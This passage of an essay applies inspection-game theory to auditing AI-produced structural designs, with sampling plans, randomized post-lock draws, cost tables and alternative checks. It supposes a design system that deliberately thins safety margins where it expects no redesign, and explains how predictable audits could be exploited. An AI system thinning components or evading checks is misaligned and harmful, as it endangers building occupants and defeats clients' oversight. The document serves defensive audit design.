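Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, originally for arms control. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following the rules, and that party breaks them, if at all, where it expects not to be caught. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

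The simplest case in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) is ticket inspection. If the fare is f and the fine is b, a passenger who travels without a ticket pays b × p on average, where p is the chance of an inspection. Passengers have no reason to cheat once p reaches f / b. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, checking one journey in 20 is enough. The inspector has to check more often for violations that are more profitable.

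The same reasoning gives a sampling plan for a structure. Suppose 40 of the 400 components are critical, and thinning one of them causes a loss of 10 units, while thinning one of the other 360 causes a loss of 1. The assessor can do 60 redesigns. Assume for now that redesigning a thinned component always reveals the thinning. A system that maximizes expected damage thins one component, and its expected gain is the loss multiplied by the chance that the assessor does not redesign that component. The assessor aims to minimize the system's highest possible expected gain. The inspector has the same aim in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Inspection-Resource Allocation* (Pearl and Goldman, 1981).

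If one class offered a higher expected gain, the system would choose it, and the assessor could do better by moving redesigns there. The best plan makes the gains equal. With coverage c₁ for the critical class and c₂ for the rest,

10 × (1 − c₁) = 1 − c₂  and  40c₁ + 360c₂ = 60

The solution is c₁ = 0.907 and c₂ = 0.066, so the assessor redesigns about 91 percent of the critical components and 7 percent of the others. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones. Its last column gives the expected loss if the system thinned all 400 components and the assessor restored only those it redesigned.

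| Plan | Critical components redesigned | Others redesigned | Gain from thinning one critical component | Gain from thinning one other | Loss remaining if all are thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 6 | 54 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 646 |
| Equal gains | 36.3 | 23.7 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 374 |
| Every critical component | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.94 | 340 |

Giving every component the same chance of being redesigned is clearly a poor plan against such a system. But the equal-gains plan is hardly better than redesigning all 40 critical components and drawing 20 of the others at random. The system's best gain is 0.94 under this simpler plan, compared with 0.93 under the equal-gains plan. The simpler plan also does better if the system thins many components at once, and it is easier to explain to a client.

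In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied the models that police at Los Angeles airport use to place checkpoints and dog patrols. In these models, the defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker learns the probabilities before choosing a target. If guards can cover any part of their schedule without covering all of it, the best schedule against an attacker who knows the probabilities is also sound against one who doesn't. This condition holds when an assessor redesigns components one by one, so an assessor worried about a single thinned component doesn't need to know whether the submitting system has seen the plan for choosing which components to redesign. However, Korzhyk and colleagues found that this result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets, as a design system could by thinning several components.

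### When detection is uncertain

Assuming that a redesign always detects a thinned component is generous, and dropping that assumption changes the answer. At a detection rate of 31 percent, a system that thins a critical component can expect a gain of 6.9 even if the assessor is certain to redesign it, compared with at most 1 for an ordinary component. Critical components remain the better target at any detection rate below about 90 percent, so against this opponent the assessor should use the whole redesign budget on them. Covering all 40 leaves 20 redesigns, which could serve as second references. At s = 0.10, a second reference would raise a component's detection rate to about 38 percent.

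An assessor rarely knows which kind of thinning to expect. If an optimiser trims without regard to consequences, its thinnest members could be among the 360 ordinary components, which this plan would never sample. The assessor can guard against that by reserving part of the budget for components drawn at random from the whole structure. Only this random part of the sample lets the assessor estimate how many thinned components remain.

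### Penalties and commitment

In the example, the system loses nothing if the assessor catches it. With a penalty, fewer redesigns may be enough. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a violator gains d if undetected and loses b if caught, so violating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds d / (b + d). If the designer loses 10 when caught, the assessor needs to cover more than 50 percent of the critical components and more than 9 percent of the others. That takes 53 redesigns, so a budget of 60 would deter a system that considers each cut separately. At a detection rate of 31 percent, even redesigning every critical component with one reference each would leave the chance of detecting a cut in that class below 50 percent.

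It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system. Its developer could lose the contract or have to pay for a full recheck, but the system might not take either into account when it designs a component. Deterrence is therefore a weaker argument for sampling AI designs than for sampling human ones.

Larger penalties can also reduce auditing without improving behavior. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to an AI system that solves problems and another party that audits its work. In equilibrium, each side's behavior leaves the other indifferent between its options. A larger penalty for the solver therefore lowers the probability of an audit but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Game theorists have debated whether this "paradox of penalties" holds when the game is repeated or has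 more players.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, find by contrast that larger penalties can only help in benefit claims and similar cases. The results probably differ because their auditor commits to audit probabilities before anyone files a claim, and so can't audit less afterwards. This is a reason to write the number of reference redesigns into the contract, so that a run of clean projects or a tight schedule doesn't gradually reduce it.

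Das and colleagues also consider audits that adapt to the claims people submit, and find that adapting brings no advantage under their assumptions. This does not count against widening a sample, because an assessor does that after finding a fault, whereas they study whether to set the audit probabilities after seeing the claims. Their model also has so many claimants that no one of them can change the overall pattern, but a single AI system might set the margins of all 400 components.

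### Locking the design before the draw

These calculations assume that the system may have the selection probabilities, but not the list of components the assessor will redesign. If it had that list before the design was locked, it could reduce the safety margins of only the other components. The assessor can therefore publish the sampling plan, but must select the components after the design is locked, using a method that nobody can predict.

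Predictable checks fail even when their average rate is right. Avenhaus reports that Munich's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although they checked passengers at close to the rate he derived from his model. One reason he gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began. An assessor who always redesigns the longest beam and never a foundation would become just as predictable to an AI system that has designed several buildings for the same client.

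NRC inspectors need less secrecy than reviewers of AI-produced designs. Between 90 and 120 days before a visit, the NRC tells a plant's managers which inspection procedures its team will use, and it may ask for documents even earlier. A plant can't easily replace a diesel generator in that time, but a design system can restore a margin in minutes. The NRC is more careful where advance knowledge would affect the result. Its 2025 procedure asks the team to keep confidential which operator actions it will review, so that the review is impartial.

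Election audits are a closer model. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2008) describes how officials choose precincts at random, count the paper ballots by hand and compare the totals with the reported ones to detect accidental or malicious errors. In Colorado, counties first submit their ballot records. Officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number, and a published program uses it to select the ballots. Nobody can know the selection while the records can still be changed, and anyone can rerun the program to confirm it.

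An assessor could do the same with little effort. After locking the design, the assessor numbers every item that could be drawn and publishes the list, the number to be drawn from each class and the program. Someone then rolls the dice in front of the client and the operator of the AI system. The list must be published before the roll, because anyone who could reorder it afterwards could choose the sample. The assessor should compile it from the drawings, since a component missing from the submitting system's schedule could never be selected. If the designer later revises the design, the assessor must make a new draw that includes components not selected the first time.

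Election auditors can guarantee more than an assessor can. Sridhar and Rivest explain that an audit with a 5 percent risk limit will detect and correct a wrong result at least 95 percent of the time. This is possible partly because a person can usually determine the vote on a paper ballot by looking at it. A reference redesign provides only another designer's judgement, so even if the components are drawn fairly, the assessor may still fail to recognise a thinned one when comparing the designs.

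### Drawing load paths instead of components

Every method so far treats components separately, but a load usually passes through several. It might pass from a roof beam through a connection, a column and a base plate to a foundation. A system could take 8 percent from each of these five components instead of 15 percent from one. With s = 0.05 and one reference, the detection rate for each component would be only 32 percent. If the assessor redesigned all five and averaged the differences, the detection rate would rise to 84 percent, provided the components varied independently.

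The disadvantage of sampling whole paths is that the same number of redesigns covers fewer separate parts of the design. Suppose the 400 components form 80 paths of five, and all ten thinned components are on two of the paths. The assessor can redesign 60 components, drawn either singly or as 12 whole paths. Drawing single components gives an 81 percent chance of including at least one thinned component, while drawing whole paths gives only a 28 percent chance.

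Accounting for false alarms makes the comparison closer. Twelve pooled tests at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent produce 0.6 false alarms on average. To produce as few from 60 separate tests, the assessor would have to set the rate at 1 percent, which would flag far fewer thinned components. With s = 0.10 and a cut of 15 percent, the chance of flagging thinning would then be 23 percent for paths and 17 percent for single components. Both chances are low, but the advantage of paths is larger for smaller cuts. If the ten components were scattered over ten paths, the two methods would do about equally well, at 18 percent for paths and 17 percent for single components, because averaging each thinned component with four sound neighbours would hide most of the cut.

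Components that back each other up are also worth redesigning together. A nuclear plant has duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, and a fault in one train usually matters much less than the same fault in both. The NRC's *Reactor Safety* (2026) therefore encourages inspectors to look at combinations of components that belong to the same accident sequence and affect more than one train. In a building, two hangers that can each hold a walkway alone would form such a pair. Thinning one might be tolerable, but thinning both removes the backup.

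### Connections, repeated parts and shared inputs

Samples often omit connections because the list they are drawn from contains only beams and columns. Connections need their own entries, but a reference designer can't design a connection without knowing the sizes of the members it joins, and revealing the submitted sizes would end the blinding. Each entry should therefore include the connection and the members that meet there, so that the reference designer chooses all of the sizes. This adds a few member designs to the work.

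The assessor should count identical parts as one item when listing components for possible redesign. If a fabricator will make forty identical beams from one drawing, they reflect a single design decision, and redesigning the most heavily loaded beam tests them all. That item should have a higher chance of selection, because a reduced margin in the drawing would weaken all forty beams. Election auditors similarly give large precincts a higher chance of selection, which can reduce the cost of an audit by a factor of two or three compared with selecting every precinct with equal probability.

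Redesigning a sample of components is not a suitable way to check the inputs that both designs share, because an error in a shared input affects both designs alike. The assessor can check all of these inputs directly, since a structure with 400 components might have only a few dozen values that many components depend on, such as the snow load or the default settings of the analysis software.

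## What does it cost, and how does it compare with other checks?

An assessor has to draw 103 of the example structure's 400 components to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten thinned ones. Designers would then repeat more than a quarter of the design work to produce designs that nobody would build. The assessor could spend the same hours on other checks, some of which find thinned components more reliably.

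### Counting the hours

The labour has three parts: producing the reference designs, evaluating both sets of designs, and explaining every difference the assessor flags.

hours = n × k × h + n × (k + 1) × e + f × x

Each of the n components has k reference redesigns, and each redesign takes h hours. Counting the submitted design, each component has k + 1 designs, and evaluating one design by both teams' methods takes e hours. The assessor flags f differences and needs x hours to explain each.

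With one reference at 8 hours each, the 103 redesigns take 824 hours. Evaluating the designs at one hour each adds 206 hours. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the assessor will flag about five sound components, and explaining them at an assumed 16 hours each takes 80 hours. With honest variation of s = 0.10, the comparison also flags 0.8 thinned components on average, which adds 13 hours. The total is 1,123 hours, or 28 weeks of one engineer's time. This excludes writing the requirements, preparing a blind briefing and deriving the loads, and much of that work stays the same however small the sample is.

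The 8-hour figure is only loosely supported. Engineers in the Lund University study were paid for up to 8 hours per task, and half of those asked found that too little. But those tasks concerned the loads and stability of a whole building. A single beam might take an hour, and an awkward connection two days. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to evaluate a reference design or explain a difference, so it is useful to check how much the total depends on each assumption.

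| Arrangement | Redesigns | Evaluation | Explanation | Total hours | Chance of flagging a thinned component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 components, engineers at 8 hours | 824 | 206 | 93 | 1,123 | 57% |
| Same, at 16 hours | 1,648 | 206 | 93 | 1,947 | 57% |
| Same, three references at 8 hours | 2,472 | 412 | 97 | 2,981 | 67% |
| 103 components, AI references | 103 | 206 | 93 | 402 | 57% |
| Same, false-alarm rate of 20 percent | 103 | 206 | 347 | 656 | 83% |
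| All 400 components, AI references | 400 | 800 | 362 | 1,562 | 98% |

The AI rows include one hour of an engineer's time per redesign, to brief the system and recalculate its design. They also assume that AI references vary as much as human ones and don't share the submission's habits, which may be far too optimistic.

Three references take 2.7 times as many hours as one and raise the chance of detection by only ten percentage points. A tighter brief that reduces s to 0.05 raises the chance to 88 percent, and the check then takes 1,141 hours plus the time spent writing the brief. The time per thinned component flagged falls from about 1,400 hours to 600.

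At the same 8 hours per component, engineers would have needed 3,200 hours to design the whole structure. If a client used an AI system to avoid that work, the check would take about a third of the hours saved. Four engineers could finish the redesigns in about five weeks, but one assessor would need another seven or eight weeks for the evaluation and explanations.

The fee for an independent human check, as a share of the design fee, would be a useful comparison, but no official or professional body appears to publish a reliable figure. A single percentage would mean little anyway, because checks differ in independence and scope. National Highways' scale runs from a check by a colleague on the design team to one by a separate organisation, and the fee for the Florida bridge review covered an analysis that left out the construction stages. Such fees also cover recalculating an existing design,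 which normally takes less work than producing a new one.

### What extra versions cost in software

The usual rule in software is that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's blog post on the recent experiments, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, repeats this rule. *Galapagos* (2024), a paper on generating program versions with language models, states that time and resources grow at least linearly with the number of versions.

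Measured overheads have been lower than the 100 percent that one complete extra version would add. Powell and colleagues cite a study of a fault-tolerant system in real use, where diversity added 42 to 71 percent to the cost of the work from functional specification to system test. Another study estimated 60 percent. The first range already excludes the requirements, which the developers wrote only once, so the versions presumably shared some of the later work too. Testing may account for part of the saving, because developers who compare versions need to design fewer tests. Bishop reports that comparing versions of the missile-defence program found as many faults as methods that took more labour.

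With N-version software, developers have to maintain every version of a program for as long as the system runs. A reference redesign avoids that cost because the reference design needs no upkeep after the comparison.

Software engineers never settled whether diversity was worth its cost. According to Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents claim that better engineering of a single version would bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity, and supporters reply that this is unproven. Popov and Strigini argue that the two sides can't resolve the dispute rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit in a given situation. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that diverse software was more reliable on average than a single version in experiments, but an average is of limited use to a client with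 one building and a fixed budget. A seeded test could provide the missing estimate of benefit for reference redesigns.

### Cheap versions and expensive judgement

AI agents have greatly reduced the work needed to produce extra versions. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, reports building five versions of a vector-drawing program with AI assistance in about 120 evening hours over seven weeks. He estimates that the same scope would normally take several developer-years. This is one developer's account of his own project, but Ron and colleagues also conclude that agents can cheaply produce enough versions for N-version programming.

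Manual testing took the largest share of the work left to Hickey, ahead of writing the specification and the versions. The colour panel alone had 98 scenarios for a person to run in each version, because automated tests missed differences in appearance and timing. When versions differed, Hickey had to decide which was right. In one case, three of four versions discarded the user's cyan, magenta and yellow settings when black reached 100 percent, and the fourth kept them. Hickey sided with the fourth, which a majority vote would have rejected, and changed the specification.

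Comparing margins involves the same kind of work. In the table, evaluation and explanation take 27 percent of the hours when engineers redesign the 103 components, and 74 percent when an AI system does. If each explanation took 40 hours instead of 16, total hours would rise by 12 percent with human references and by 35 percent with AI references. Another AI system could write the explanations, but an engineer would still have to review them because AI judges tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

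Because AI redesigns take less time, an assessor should allocate hours differently. With AI references, accepting a 20 percent false-alarm rate raises the chance of flagging at least one thinned component from 57 to 83 percent. This brings the total to 656 hours, still far less than 103 human redesigns would take at the lower rate. Redesigning all 400 components also becomes feasible, though about seven of the ten thinned components would still go unflagged.

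All of this assumes that the AI references are independent of the submission. Procter (2023), in *Is Design Diversity Essential / Effective / Practical for Critical Systems?*, defines practicality as efficacy divided by cost, and suggests that AI tools could change this ratio dramatically by lowering the cost. But the tools can also lower the efficacy. Hickey's versions were cheap partly because they shared a 23,000-line specification and an interpreter that he reused or ported between languages. He acknowledges that they were not independent, and an error in the shared material could have appeared in all five.

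Using separate agents and models doesn't guarantee independence either. A client might get ten AI references for the price of one engineer's, but they would add nothing if all ten cut margins in the same places as the submitted design. To get a reference from a designer with different habits, the client may have to pay for a human team, or pay someone to find an AI system with a different background and give it different tools and a different objective.

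### Other ways to spend the hours

The table compares a reference redesign with four other checks on the example structure. Recalculation is costed at an assumed 2 hours per component.

| Check | Thinned components | Overstated margins | Shared trimming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference redesign | Sometimes, if drawn | Yes, through cross-evaluation | No | 1,123 hours for 103 components |
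| Independent recalculation | No | Yes | No | 800 hours for all 400 |
| Prescribed minimum reserve | Yes, below the minimum | Only with recalculation | Yes, below the minimum | Extra material |
| Load test | Only at a raised load | Yes | Only at a raised load | Specimens, equipment and delay |
| Human design of 40 critical components | Prevents AI thinning there | Only with recalculation | Avoids AI habits there | 320 hours and slower revisions |

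Recalculation is the best-value check against overstated margins, and the other paper checks depend on it. It covers every component, so no sampling is needed. Recalculation alone can't identify a thinned component, but it gives the client a full set of true margins to compare with those of older buildings.

A client can also forbid thin margins. If the requirements set a minimum margin of 0.20, all ten thinned components fail without any reference designer or statistical test. Shared trimming no longer matters, because the limit doesn't come from another designer. Assuming that steel use is proportional to capacity, restoring the ten components takes about 0.4 percent more steel. If the AI system would otherwise have cut all 400 components to 102 kN, the rule requires about 18 percent more steel, and some of that may be waste that a good engineer would have removed.

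The minimum is hard to choose because an optimiser will treat it as the new target. If a connection should have a capacity of 150 kN because its load is uncertain, the system could cut it to 120 kN and still meet the minimum. The client could set a higher minimum for connections, but would need to know how much reserve sound practice leaves in each type of component.

A load test would catch the strut with the falsely fixed end, but a thinned component would pass because it can still carry the required 100 kN. Raising the test load to 115 kN would in principle distinguish a capacity of 102 kN from one of 120 kN, but that amounts to enforcing a minimum margin of 0.15. The tester would also have to allow for the actual strength of each specimen, since codes assume cautious material strengths and real components are usually stronger than their design values. Testing happens only after a component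 is made, when changing its size may mean making it again and altering whatever connects to it.

It may be simplest to have people design the most critical components. Designing 40 components at 8 hours each takes 320 hours. Using reference redesigns to check 40 AI-designed components would take about 430 hours, including evaluation and two false alarms, and at a detection rate of 31 percent would miss most thinned margins. Building the engineers' designs takes less time and is safer than using them only for comparison.

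This does nothing for the other 360 components, and engineers can also overstate or trim margins, so their work needs a recalculation too. It also slows the project down, because the AI system has to design around sizes that people have chosen, and a late change to the loads sends those 40 components back to the engineers.

### When a redesign is worth paying for

Recalculating all 400 components and having engineers design the 40 critical ones would take 1,120 hours, almost exactly as long as the 103 human redesigns. Adding a minimum reserve takes very little labour. For a building made of ordinary beams and columns, I expect this combination to be the better use of time in nearly every case, because it catches overstated margins throughout the building and leaves no component below the chosen reserve.

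A reference redesign adds to the other checks when nobody can say in advance how much reserve a component should have. One example is the connection that should have had 150 kN, which passes a recalculation and meets the minimum. But engineers probably also differ most over components like this, so a single reference is hard to interpret. The assessor would do better to spend the budget on several references for each of a few such components, all produced from a tight brief, than to spread it over a hundred ordinary members.

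Engineers can also use redesigns to test the AI system rather than one building. Redesigning 20 components and pooling the results, to check whether safety margins were cut throughout a design, takes about 200 hours. A client who commissions many buildings designed by the same system could spread those hours over all of them, although the result would no longer be valid once the developer changed the system.

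Reference redesigns may be most economical when used to set minimum safety margins. If five engineers each designed one example of each of ten common component types, the work would take about 400 hours and show how much margin they leave in each type. The client could then write those margins into the requirements for later projects and check designs against them by recalculation alone.
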